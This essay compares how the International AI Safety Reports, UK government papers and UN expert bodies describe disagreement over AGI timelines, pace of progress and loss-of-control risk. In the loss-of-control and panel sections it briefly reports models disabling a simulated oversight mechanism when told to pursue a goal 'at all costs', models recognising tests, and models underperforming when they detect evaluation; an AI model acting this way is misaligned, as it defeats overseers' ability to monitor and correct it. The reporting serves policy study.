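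The summary states that experts disagree about when such scenarios might occur, how plausible they are and how hard it would be to reduce the risk. One key question is whether developers will build sufficiently capable AI agents (systems that plan and act towards goals with little supervision) in the "medium-term". The interim report does not say how many years that covers. It says that researchers had no agreed method for estimating when the relevant capabilities would arrive.

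The interim report added that solving the technical problems might or might not take many years of preparatory work. This uncertainty makes the lack of a timeline matter more. If preparation takes ten years and dangerous systems are fifteen years away, a government has some time to spare, but if they are five years away, it is already late. The report did not estimate either period and told policymakers to judge for themselves how cautious to be.

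This section of the interim report does include a count of experts: several hundred AI researchers had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But the statement did not mention loss of control or give a date, and a list of signatures doesn't show how many people declined to sign. The report also warned that scientists' opinions cannot replace research. That caution is reasonable, but it applies equally to the report's claims about what "some experts" believe, which make up much of its discussion of timing.

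The report's conclusion goes a little further than this neutral treatment. It argues that because progress "might continue to be rapid", the precautionary principle (roughly, that a lack of proof is no excuse for ignoring a serious danger) implies an urgent need to build consensus and to spend resources on understanding and addressing the risks. This was close to a policy recommendation, which the group's mandate excluded, and it shows that its writers did not think governments should wait for the disagreement to be resolved.

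### Who dissented?

The Expert Advisory Panel saw a near-final draft, and only one of its 32 members, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, had his disagreement printed on the page headed "Differing views". He objected to the report's negative tone, and worried that readers might think the outlook for humanity was bleak whatever anyone did, and that this would weaken the report's influence on policymakers. In a second note, he asked for later editions to cover the effects of generative AI on education, democracy and the supply of information, and to include human rights assessments, which he considered a significant omission from this one.

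Neither note concerned the pace of progress, but this does not mean that the other 31 members agreed about it. The contributors said in the summary that "we continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", including questions about capabilities, though they did not list them. Panel members had little reason to object to a sentence that allowed for every view, whether they expected human-level AI within five years or never. The page recorded only panel members' views, so it does not show what the writers and senior advisers thought.

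In his note as chair, just before the dissent, Bengio wrote that the field was far from consensus on many important questions and that the short deadline had forced difficult choices about scope. He wanted the next edition to say more clearly, in some cases, how convincing particular studies were, and to judge the state of the science more concisely and with more nuance. That would have been a step towards the IPCC's ratings of evidence. He also promised more on the environment and on unequal access to AI, but did not list forecasts of progress.

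He had kept private companies out of the drafting to avoid conflicts of interest, and now invited them to submit evidence. Excluding them was easy to defend, since companies that sell AI have an interest in what governments believe about it. But it was a drawback for this topic in particular, because staff at those companies knew which models were in preparation and most outsiders did not.

### The UK papers of October 2023

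Some of the interim report's language had already appeared in *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper that the UK government published a week before the Bletchley summit and said did not represent government policy. Its eight reviewers included Bengio and three people who later became senior advisers to the interim report, Arvind Narayanan, Paul Christiano and John McDermid. Both documents open with the same sentence about a "technological revolution", but the second sentence differs slightly. *Frontier AI* said that AI promised to transform "nearly every aspect" of life, while the interim report said "many aspects of our society and economy".

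The discussion paper also put the disagreement about timing more starkly, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *UK Government publishes “Frontier AI”*. Some experts believed developers might soon build highly capable general-purpose AI agents, while others doubted anyone ever would. Such agents might exceed human experts in political strategy, weapons design or improving themselves. The paper called catastrophic loss of control a "hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

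The 2023 passage does not use the term AGI, but "soon" and "never" are vague positions on a timeline. The interim report instead described the main disagreement as one between slow and extremely rapid progress. This wording was more useful for the next few years, because a government can check whether systems are improving quickly. But it obscured the disagreement over whether highly capable agents were possible at all, which some experts in the 2023 passage doubted. The interim report's section on future progress mentions only researchers who thought human-level AI would require breakthroughs, which is a milder doubt.

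Officials published the discussion paper with several annexes. Annex A, *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), said the most advanced models would likely become more capable in the short term. The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) consulted more than 50 experts for it between April and September 2023. Annex C set out scenarios for AI in a particular year, 2030. The interim report's section on future progress contains no scenarios of that kind.

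Outsiders were more willing to use the term AGI. *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks* (2023), a note on the UK papers by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, described the risks under discussion as ranging from "artificial general intelligence threatening our existence" to deepfakes that erode trust in digital information.

### What readers were told in May 2024

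The UK government published the interim report on 17 May 2024, a few days before the next AI summit, in Seoul. The government's web page for the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* lists about ten takeaways. One repeats that experts expect slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress. The page omits the stronger contrast in the highlights, so its readers don't learn that some experts considered a slowdown by far the most likely outcome.

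*AI experts 'uncertain' on technology's future, report says* (Landi, 2024), published in the *Independent* on the same day as the interim report, told readers that experts disagreed about what AI could do now, how its abilities might develop, and how likely extreme risks were. The article does not mention AGI, the three speeds of progress, or the argument over scaling. It quotes Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary who had commissioned the report, on the importance of international cooperation and of capturing AI's opportunities safely, but not on how soon governments might need to be ready.

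## How did the International AI Safety Reports of 2025 and 2026 change the way they reported it?

In January 2025, the first full *International AI Safety Report* kept the interim report's three possible speeds of AI progress. Its executive summary repeated that experts "variously support the possibility" of all three. The section on future capabilities made a stronger claim that cited evidence as well as opinion: "Both expert opinions and available evidence support each of these trajectories." Evidence can support three incompatible futures only if it is weak, or if different pieces of it bear on different parts of the question.

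Training runs were growing and scores on programming and science tests were climbing, which suggested that rapid progress would continue. Developers were also using AI to write training software and help design chips. This might speed up progress, though the 2025 International AI Safety Report noted that hardly anyone had studied the effect. But systems still failed in odd ways. When researchers added obviously irrelevant sentences to primary-school maths problems, the accuracy of a preview of o1, then OpenAI's newest model, fell by 17.5%.

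The key findings leave out the sharpest contrast of 2024, in which some experts thought a slowdown "by far most likely". Instead, they contrast views about risks. Some experts think large effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control are "decades away", while others think AI could harm whole societies within the next few years. Including a rough date for each side is an improvement, but the key findings put four very different risks in one sentence. An expert could easily expect serious AI hacking next year and loss of control in 2060, or never.

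The writers again reported "substantial disagreement" about whether developers could reach human-level AI on most cognitive tasks by scaling and refining existing methods. They also had a new model to consider, o1, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering and so can use more computing power on a hard question. It scored 94.8% on MATH, the test on which GPT-4 had first scored 42.5%. The writers thought that using more computing power to answer questions might overcome some earlier limitations, or sustain progress if larger training runs stopped producing gains, as some sceptics expected.

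The full report's forecasts of inputs extended further ahead than the interim report's and were a little firmer. The interim report had expected the largest training runs of 2026 to use 40 to 100 times as much computing power as those of 2023. The full report put this at roughly 100 times, and at 10,000 times by 2030 if the trend held. It also said that continuing to scale at the current pace would more likely than not become infeasible after the 2020s. The writers never made a comparable judgement about capabilities, stating which outcome was more likely and by when.

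### The note on o3

The 2025 report covered evidence up to 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January 2025, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a two-page first-person note at the front. He wrote that o3 had done much better than any earlier model on some of the field's hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning, and had beaten many human experts on some of them. One result was a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently".

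In his note, the chair concluded that the pace of advances "may remain high or even accelerate", which leaves out slow progress. The report still gave a range from slow to extremely rapid progress, but a footnote at that point in the key findings referred readers to his note. Careful readers therefore saw a range with no indication of which pace was more likely and, a few pages earlier, the chair leaning towards the faster half of it.

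The admission about the reasoning test also deserves some weight. It is one case, but in it experts expected slower progress than occurred, and the report's section on capabilities says that progress on common tests had often surpassed experts' expectations. The report did not shift the range in response to either passage.

A front note can only partly bring a yearly report on AI up to date. The risk chapters had gone through months of drafting and review on the assumption that o1 was the state of the art. Bengio could not redo them in a few weeks, so he asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since. He also acknowledged that his new evidence was much weaker than the report's usual evidence. It consisted of a company's early figures for a model it had not released, with no public information on how the model did at open-ended work. He included the figures because a report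 on the state of the science would otherwise have left out the most important recent result.

### The Key Updates

By October 2025 the team had begun publishing more than once a year. In his foreword to the first Key Update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), Bengio wrote that one report a year could not keep up with a field where significant changes could happen within months, and sometimes weeks.

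The update makes firm claims about the past year. The best systems had reached the gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. They solved over 60% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, up from about 40% in late 2024 and almost none at the start of that year. The length of the software and reasoning tasks they completed half the time had grown from 18 minutes to more than two hours in a year.

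Bengio and colleagues reported failures just as firmly. In a simulated software company, the best AI agents finished 30% of 175 office tasks, and in a test of open-ended web tasks, the best model succeeded 12% of the time. Rephrasing test questions could cut reasoning models' performance by up to 65%, which some researchers took as a sign that the models were matching patterns rather than really reasoning.

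The update's language on progress became firmer, but only about what had already happened. It covers little about the future, with no version of the slow-to-extremely-rapid formula and no forecast of the overall pace. Its one precise prediction comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which expected that by 2027 AI would "almost certainly (95-100% confidence)" make cyberattacks more effective and efficient. The climate panel uses the same kind of calibrated language. The update's own statement that AI systems "could soon" help people develop biological weapons gives no range for "could" and no period for "soon".

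Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) devoted the second update, issued in November, to safeguards. Their only point relevant to timing was that the rapid pace of development makes it harder to test whether safeguards work under realistic conditions.

### Four futures for 2030

The larger change came in the February 2026 report, whose panel no longer had a nominee from the United States. In his foreword, Bengio said the team had drawn on new work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and practised forecasters, "to present more specific scenarios and forecasts". He wanted to help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes despite the uncertainty.

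Bengio and colleagues changed the wording, writing in the executive summary that between now and 2030 progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. This improves on the old wording in several ways. It has an end date, and "current rates" defines the middle path more clearly than "rapidly" did. It also gives possible causes for the other two paths, with shortages of data or energy leading to a slowdown and AI that speeds up AI research leading to an acceleration. The sentence no longer mentions experts, and it describes how AI might progress instead of reporting opinions about it. Australian officials repeated the same range to 2030 in their web summary of the report.

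Behind the formula stand four scenarios from OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026), which the Safety Report condenses into two pages.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | How the world gets there | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do many tasks that take people hours, but make things up and need a lot of human help | Bigger training runs and reasoning methods stop paying off, or money, computing power or new ideas run short | Airliners, which got faster from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off |
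| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can work on a computer and correct their own errors, but are poor at learning new skills | Existing methods bring smaller gains, and investors become less willing to pay for more | Antibiotics, after the easy discoveries of the 1940s to 1960s |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer, with people setting the direction | Training runs keep growing, and new algorithms overcome current limits | Moore's law, the doubling of chips' computing power about every two years |
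| Progress accelerates | Equivalents of human remote workers that match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and revise their own broad goals | Growth continues or speeds up, with breakthroughs and more and more help from AI in building AI | DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 |

The report calls all four paths plausible, gives no probability for any of them, and says there is little expert consensus on which is most likely. Its introduction says that "most experts expect that AI will continue to improve", which suggests that few of them would choose the stall as the most likely path, but doesn't indicate which of the other three they would choose.

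A scenario is a coherent story about one way things could go, while a forecast gives the probability of an event that can be checked later, so others can score a forecaster's record. Planners use a set of scenarios to test a plan against each story. They can ask whether a government laboratory for testing AI would still be worth its cost if progress stalled, and whether it would be large enough if progress accelerated, without knowing how likely either is. A finance ministry does need those probabilities to decide how much to spend on the laboratory and how much on fighting fraud. An official who gives each of the four scenarios a 25% chance, or the last one 2%, has made up those numbers.

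Saying that "experts disagree" is less useful than either, because it describes people's opinions in 2026, which events in 2030 can't change. With the scenarios, an official at least knows what to look for. For example, if AI systems in 2028 still can't learn anything new on the job, the first two scenarios become more likely.

### AGI under another name

The 2025 report mentions AGI once in its introduction, to distinguish it from general-purpose AI, and gives no date for it. In the 2026 report, the term does not appear in the executive summary, the introduction or the section on capabilities by 2030. But the fourth scenario describes AI systems "as or more capable than humans across most or all capability dimensions". This matches the earlier editions' definition of AGI, which had to match people on "all or almost all" cognitive tasks, except that "most" is somewhat weaker than "almost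 all" and the scenario's systems still lag behind people at physical work, which the definition doesn't require.

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which had nominees from 29 countries, described something very close to AGI by 2030 as plausible. Earlier editions had given no year for human-level AI. An official who searched the new report for "AGI" might well miss the change, and one who found the scenario could not tell whether "plausible" meant 3% or 40%.

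The OECD's scenarios are only partly independent of the Safety Report. In its acknowledgements, the OECD thanked the Safety Report's writing team for discussions and input, and named nine external experts for substantial contributions. One was Bengio, six were among his senior advisers for the 2026 report, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and another came from the UK's AI Security Institute, which supplies part of the report's secretariat. Both documents describe a collaboration, so officials shouldn't count them as separate judgements that human-level AI by 2030 is plausible.

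The practical reason for working this way may have been that the UK's 2023 terms ruled out new material. A partner could publish scenarios in its own paper, and the Safety Report could then cite them like any other source. According to a notice on the OECD page *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the paper combined expert insights with the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, which were still in beta.

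### The forecasts

The forecasts that the report took from the Forecasting Research Institute are about specific outcomes, not human-level AI or the overall pace of progress. Experts gave a 50% chance that AI would answer 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. The median forecast was that AI would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. The experts also expected driverless vehicles to still be in limited use by then.

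The 2026 report comes closest to giving a probability that AI progress will accelerate when it cites a pilot study. The study's organisers asked how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a good record of prediction. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% if AI systems first became better than human researchers at month-long research projects.

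These figures are more informative than "some experts". They show that the two groups' estimates differed by a factor of more than two, and that neither group considered a tripling of speed likely, though neither dismissed it. They also identify an event that would change people's minds. They still aren't the probability of the OECD's fourth scenario, because AI progress could triple in speed for two years and fall short of human level, or reach human level by 2030 at a steadier rate. The study appears in a passage on research automation, several pages from the summary, where a busy official was unlikely to see it.

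The report's other numbers came from extrapolation. AI systems could complete well-specified software tasks that take people 30 minutes, with 80% success, and the length of such tasks had been doubling every seven months. The report says that if this trend continued, AI systems would handle tasks that take people several days by 2030. The estimate depends heavily on whether "by 2030" means the start or the end of that year. Counting from the end of 2025, the trend gives about 58 hours, or seven working days, at the start of 2030 and about 190 hours, or more than a working month, at the end. The later figure agrees with the OECD's third scenario.

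The figures for computing power are also inconsistent. The section's key points give 125-fold growth in the largest training runs by 2030, but the main text gives 3,000-fold, based on fivefold growth a year. The lower figure equals three years of growth at that rate and the higher one about five, and the report does not reconcile them. The 2025 report put the power needed for the largest training runs of 2030 at 1 to 5 gigawatts, and the 2026 report put it at 4 to 16. Forecasts of capabilities are unlikely to be more stable, since these forecasts of inputs changed that much in a year even though companies announce their data centres in advance.

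Bengio and colleagues judged that developments in 2025 had largely fitted the "rapid" paths in the previous edition, which were in the middle of their range. They still kept the whole range for the next five years. That is defensible, since one year of rapid progress doesn't rule out a plateau, but they might have said whether it had made a plateau any less likely.

### Loss of control

The 2025 and 2026 reports changed the account of loss of control in opposite directions. The interim report had listed three positions: that it was implausible, that it was likely, and that it was unlikely but serious. The 2025 executive summary kept all three and added a time frame, "within the next several years". The 2025 report could not rule out that AI would gain the necessary capabilities within several years if progress was extremely rapid, but considered this unlikely otherwise.

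An official can use that to calculate an upper limit on how likely the capabilities are, which she could not get from the interim report. Suppose she puts the chance of extremely rapid progress at 20% and takes "unlikely" to mean one in ten. Even if extremely rapid progress made the capabilities certain, their total probability would be 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28%. The figures are invented, but the method is sound. The chance of losing control would be lower still, because the writers treated whether systems would use such capabilities against people as a separate question.

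The 2026 executive summary leaves out the experts' positions. It says that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control and are improving in relevant areas. The section on loss of control describes two positions instead of the earlier three. Some experts consider the scenarios implausible, and others think them likely enough to deserve attention because of their severity. The second group now includes both the people who thought loss of control likely to occur and those who put it at perhaps 1%. The key points no longer mention the next several years.

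The International AI Safety Report 2026 drops the time frame but explains more about where the disagreement comes from. Bengio and colleagues trace it to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave, and where people will deploy it. They also report that models had begun to recognise tests as tests more often, and that in one laboratory study models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism after researchers told them to reach a goal "at all costs". Because this evidence is stronger than what the 2025 edition had, it is harder to understand why they say only that the timeline to dangerous levels "remains uncertain".

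### The argument over the evidence dilemma

Both reports say this uncertainty matters because of the evidence dilemma. The 2025 report illustrated it with cheating at school and university, which went from negligible to widespread within a year once students had chatbots. No institution that waited for good data could have prepared. By 2026, helping policymakers with the dilemma had become the report's stated purpose. According to the summary, acting too early could entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data could leave society exposed.

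That wording makes the two mistakes look about equal, which they may not be. A government that goes by expected cost should take a precaution when the probability of the danger exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would avert. For a £1 billion precaution that would avert a £50 billion loss, that threshold is 2%. The reports give no probability to compare with the threshold. A government that considers the potential loss enormous might act anyway, while a government that doubts the danger is real will read the same paragraph as a reason to wait.

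Stephen Casper, who helped write both full reports, argued against waiting for proof before regulating AI in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), written with David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. They argued that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect the risks that are hardest to study, and that tobacco companies and other industries have long used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They wanted governments to start with rules that produce evidence. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* supports part of their argument, since it describes how little companies share about their systems, especially before release. Officials who wait for proof therefore depend on the companies they would regulate to provide it.

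The opposing case is that early impressions of AI are often wrong, so rules based on them will be wrong too. In one experiment, software developers believed AI tools were making them faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%. Systems that diagnose as well as doctors in research settings often take another three to five years to reach wide use, so a rule written for rapid deployment might have nothing to regulate. Bengio and colleagues calculate that if algorithms keep improving at the top of the estimated range, developers could match a given capability with 10 to 100 times less computing power by 2030. A law that applied only above a fixed amount of computing power would then miss the systems it was meant for.

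These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the objections are strongest against detailed rules on what AI may do, while Casper and his co-authors mostly wanted rules on what companies must test and disclose. The remaining dispute is over who bears the burden of proof. Some frameworks described in the 2025 report introduce safeguards once evidence of danger appears, while others require the developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it. In 2025 several companies in effect accepted the second approach for biological weapons. They added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop such weapons, although nobody had shown that they would.

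Waiting for conclusive evidence is a worse strategy for AGI timelines than for most risks. Researchers still can't tell when particular abilities will appear, so the evidence may arrive only when AGI is very near. The 2026 report called contingency planning across several scenarios "essential", which is strong language for a report that is not allowed to recommend policy. It also suggested monitoring results on real-world tasks, the rate of new algorithms, and the appearance of new kinds of abilities in the meantime.

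## How did the United Nations bodies handle the same disagreement?

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, the UN's first expert group on AI, had a practical reason to care how soon powerful systems might arrive. Under its terms of reference, it could recommend the functions, form and timelines of a new international agency to govern AI, and it is hard to say when such an agency should open without some view of when the world would need it.

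### An agency, but not yet

Under the terms of reference, the members were to write two reports. The first, published in December 2023, set out principles for new institutions and the functions they might need to perform. The second, published in September 2024, reaffirmed the earlier findings on opportunities and risks and added seven recommendations, a survey of experts and a discussion of the possible agency. The proposals became much more specific in those nine months, but the account of the risks changed less.

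The members wrote that they had met people who foresaw boundless benefits from AI and people who feared unemployment or even human extinction. The members did not know which future was more likely, so they concentrated on the near term. But the disagreement they described is about whether AI will turn out well, which is a separate question from when AGI will arrive. People in either group could expect AGI in 2030 or in 2080.

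Elsewhere the Advisory Body was surprisingly definite about the pace of change. It saw a "high probability of technical breakthroughs" that would dramatically change the models then in use, and cited this as a reason to create a small, adaptable AI office at the UN. It did not say when it expected these breakthroughs, and it cited no evidence for them in that passage. Four months earlier, Bengio's team had described major conceptual breakthroughs as rare and unpredictable. The two groups may have meant different things by "breakthrough", but an official who read both reports would have had trouble reconciling them.

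On the agency, the members decided against recommending one for the time being. Nobody had yet made the case for a body with powers to monitor and enforce, they wrote, and governments had little appetite for an expensive new organisation. They named developments that might change this:

- the prospect that developers would build AI systems nobody could control or contain;
- the use of systems that nobody could trace to a person, a company or a state;
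- signs of "superintelligence", a term for AI that far surpasses people, which the members said did not yet exist.

The last of these is a poor trigger for starting to build an institution. Superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI, so a government that waited for signs of it might start work after AGI had arrived. The members themselves warned that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to emerge. Such work can be slow. In the historical example they gave, states first agreed limits on chemical weapons in 1899 and did not conclude the Chemical Weapons Convention until 1993.

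The first trigger is more useful because the prospect of a system can exist years before the system does. But someone has to judge how likely the system is and how soon it might arrive, and the Advisory Body left that to others. It suggested a "watching brief" for distinguished experts and said its proposed scientific panel could commission research on when an agency might become necessary. It also wanted the panel to identify areas of scientific consensus on technology trends each year.

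A notice at the front of the final report describes it as a "majority consensus" that no member has to endorse in full. On a plain reading, a large minority could have disagreed with any given sentence, and the notice does not identify who disagreed or about what. This omission matters more than usual because some members had inside knowledge of AI development, including co-chair James Manyika of Google and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI. Bengio had kept companies out of the drafting of his report. The UN included people who worked at them, but readers can't tell what those people thought about the pace of progress.

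### The AI Risk Global Pulse Check

The Advisory Body polled experts, which Bengio's team had no mandate to do. At the Advisory Body's request, the office of the UN's technology envoy ran the AI Risk Global Pulse Check from 13 to 25 May 2024. The organisers invited people from their own networks and the Advisory Body's, including participants in its earlier expert discussions, then added others whom respondents and regional networks suggested. They received 348 replies from 68 countries. Half the respondents were nationals of countries in the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes the United States, Canada and Australia.

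About three-quarters of the respondents reported expertise in the government, politics, law or ethics of AI and related technology. Just over a third had technical expertise in training or developing AI. They answered in a personal capacity. The main questions covered the 18 months to about November 2025.

| Question about the next 18 months | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will the pace of technical change in AI speed up, compared with the last three months? | 74% said yes |
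| Will the pace of adoption and application speed up, compared with the last three months? | 89% said yes, including 34% who expected it to speed up substantially |
| How concerned are you that harms from AI will become substantially more serious or widespread? | 71% were concerned or very concerned |

The organisers also asked about fourteen kinds of harm. The shares who were concerned or very concerned were highest for these:

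| Kind of harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to the integrity of information | 78% |
| Use of AI by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from control and ownership of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors | 72% |
| Discrimination, particularly against marginalised groups | 67% |
| Use by states that harms individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65% |

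A majority were this concerned about twelve of the fourteen harms. Fewer than half were this concerned about the other two, unintended autonomous actions by AI systems (which included loss of control) and unintended interactions between several systems.

Unlike the Bletchley series, the survey gave officials a count of how many experts expected faster progress. But officials could learn little from that count about when AGI would arrive. Faster progress would bring it sooner, but the date also depends on the current pace and how much progress is still needed. Someone who thought AI was already advancing very fast, and would reach human level by 2028 at that pace, should have answered that the pace would stay the same, while someone who thought AGI was a century away could have expected a burst of new models and answered that it would speed up.

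The wording caused other problems. The organisers gave the "development / release of new models" as an example of technical change, so a respondent could expect more releases without expecting systems to become much more capable. The three-month baseline was also so short that a few big announcements, or a lack of them, could make the recent pace look unusual.

The 18-month window makes the answers about harm even harder to interpret. An expert who expected loss of control to become a serious danger in 2032 could truthfully have said in May 2024 that she wasn't concerned about the period to late 2025. The low figure for autonomous actions is therefore weak evidence that experts dismissed the risk. It is at least as consistent with experts believing that the danger was real but several years off. However, one in six of those who were very concerned about unintended harms mentioned AI agents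 as a trend likely to have surprising or significant effects on risk by 2025.

Ratings of concern also combine how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. A respondent might be very concerned about disinformation because it is almost certain to get worse, and equally concerned about a catastrophe they think has a 3% chance of happening. An official can't tell from "very concerned" how likely or how severe the respondent thinks the harm would be.

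The percentages also don't describe AI experts in general, because the organisers did not draw a random sample. The respondents were people known to a UN office, who may not be typical of the field. The organisers called them a "strong, balanced global sample", and they do represent regions and genders well. Regional balance mattered because answers differed by region. Average concern on a five-point scale was 4.26 among Africans and 3.79 among respondents from Asia and the Pacific.

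Among people with experience building AI, 71% expected faster technical change, compared with 76% of the others. With samples of roughly 130 and 220 people, a gap that small could easily be chance. Those with experience building AI were more likely to expect faster adoption, at 94% compared with 87%.

Officials could reasonably conclude from the Pulse Check that most of these experts did not expect a pause in which regulators could catch up. The same respondents could have estimated the probability that AGI, under a stated definition, would exist by 2030. This one extra question would have produced a much more useful result for a group deciding whether the world needed an agency.

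### The scientific panel's first report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took over the scientific side of this work in 2026. Its 40 members reused the Advisory Body's notice almost word for word, but changed "majority consensus" to "broad consensus". They also kept its statement that members were in "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

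The panel mentioned AGI once in its preliminary report of July 2026, in a passage on how the meaning of "AI" has shifted. Superintelligence appears in the same sentence and nowhere else in the body of the report. The panel made general-purpose AI its main subject, as Bengio's team had. It has not yet taken up the question of an agency, and the General Assembly did not ask it to when setting its terms.

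The report still bears on the Advisory Body's first trigger. The panel wrote that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that keeping AI agents controllable as their abilities grow is an unsolved problem. An official who compared the two UN reports could fairly conclude that the prospect of uncontrollable AI had become more serious since 2024, but would still have no estimate of how soon such a system might exist.

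The panel has a mandate to document disagreements. Its most direct attempt to do so is a list of seven subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including productivity, jobs, biological and chemical misuse, and the effectiveness of governance. The list doesn't include the pace of future AI progress or the arrival of human-level AI, so readers won't learn from it that scientists disagree about timelines. Because the panel offered the seven subjects as examples, the omission doesn't mean that its members considered these questions settled.

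The members reported disagreement about the economy in much more detail. They cited forecasts that differ by a factor of ten or more:

- a cautious estimate that AI will add less than 1% over ten years to total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital;
- intermediate estimates that it will raise GDP by 5 to 7% over the same period;
- a scenario of full automation in which output rises about tenfold and real wages fall sharply.

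The panel also cited a large survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters. The median economist expected US productivity to grow by 1.2% a year to 2030, or by 1.9 to 2.0% if AI advanced rapidly. The main text describes the 1.2% as AI's own contribution to growth, but a footnote gives it as total growth, which would be a much weaker claim about AI. The panel was thus willing to publish other people's forecasts, with medians and conditions, and could have reported a survey on AGI in the same way.

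According to the footnote, most of the economists' disagreement remained when they considered the same scenario for AI. The panel concluded that the debate is about how labour markets absorb AI, "not whether AI advances". The survey supports the claim about labour markets, but it doesn't rule out disagreement about AI's progress, because economists who disagree about jobs under a fixed scenario may also disagree about which scenario will happen.

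### How fast, according to the panel?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was firm about recent progress, writing that improvement "has not slowed down and is potentially accelerating". The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be hard for general-purpose models, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The best result on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The panel added that AI had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad significantly earlier than many experts had predicted.

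The panel cited the International AI Safety Report of 2026 for its judgement that experts had underestimated AI, and for several other points, including the evidence dilemma. An official who reads that judgement in both series is therefore getting it from one source, though the evidence behind it may be good.

The panel's main forward-looking figure is that the length of certain software tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling every four to seven months. The panel added that if this continues, agents "will soon complete tasks" that take programmers days or weeks, but it did not say how soon. The range of four to seven months probably covers an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one, rather than uncertainty about a single number. In a chart the panel adapted from the research group Epoch AI, the doubling time was 6.6 months in the earlier period and 4.6 months from October 2024.

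Planners should use the faster figure if they think the recent acceleration is real, or something nearer the slower one if they think it is a temporary effect of new training methods. The panel did not say which figure its members preferred or whether they disagreed. The same chart shows a combined index of about 40 tests rising by 15.3 points a year after April 2024, up from 8.1 points a year before that.

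The panel also gave reasons to distrust such measurements. Besides the known problem of memorised answers, models that detect a test may perform below their ability, which makes scores for dangerous abilities too low. Many tests are also now too easy to distinguish between strong models. Research tasks are a better guide to whether AI will speed up its own development. On one set of these tasks, AI agents did better than human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks. The panel called these results a lower bound because models had improved since.

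A short passage headed "Possible future artificial intelligence trajectories" comes closest to a timeline. It lists what the members expect at three stages:

- In the short term, developers build larger models, reasoning models become common and early agents handle real-world tasks.
- In the medium term, AI gains models of the world that support causal reasoning, agents work in coordinated networks, and governance frameworks become established.
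- In the long term, agents organise and improve themselves, and the technology accelerates exponentially.

The panel attached no years to these stages, so one reader could take "long-term" to mean 2032 and another 2070, and both could agree with the whole passage. Although the heading refers to several trajectories, the stages describe a single path that ends with AI that improves itself. The 2026 Safety Report, which the panel cited, offered four alternatives for 2030, including one in which progress stalls. The nearest equivalent in the UN text is a sentence saying that a "double shortage" of energy and good data hampers steady progress.

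The passage also leaves out an important scientific disagreement about how hard it is to achieve causal reasoning and models of the world. The sceptics of 2024 thought these might take major breakthroughs, but the panel listed them as a medium-term development. The entry on governance is similarly optimistic, even though the panel complained on an earlier page that governance was failing to keep pace.

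The UN report described a sequence of developments that experts with very different timelines could all accept. It gave readers little sign that these experts disagreed, whereas the Safety Reports at least reported the disagreement.

### What the co-chairs said at the launch

At the launch on 1 July 2026, the two co-chairs went well beyond the written text in discussing the future of AI, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*.

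| Subject | In the report | At the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Current pace | Improvement has not slowed and may be accelerating | Ressa: the pace is accelerating |
| A plateau | Shortages of energy and data hamper steady progress | Bengio: some researchers think AI has reached one; there is no evidence for this, but companies could hit a wall next month |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Some forecasters expect it to accelerate progress; self-improving agents come in the long term | Bengio: this is a plausible scenario, and some people in companies say it may be as close as 18 months to two years |

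Bengio told reporters that the report "really hammers" the uncertainty of AI's future development. That description fits the Safety Report he had chaired five months earlier better than it fits the UN text, which stresses how fast AI has moved and how poorly people can measure it but says little about other courses progress might take. Bengio gave the best account of the disagreement when a South African journalist asked him about urgency.

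Eighteen months to two years from the launch would be between January and July 2028. Bengio was describing AI that matches the best human researchers in AI itself and then designs better successors. That could happen before AI matches people at most other work, so this was not a forecast of AGI. He was passing on what some company staff say, and they have a commercial interest in sounding close to success. He said he was agnostic himself and had no crystal ball. The panel's written report contains no such date, from companies or anyone else.

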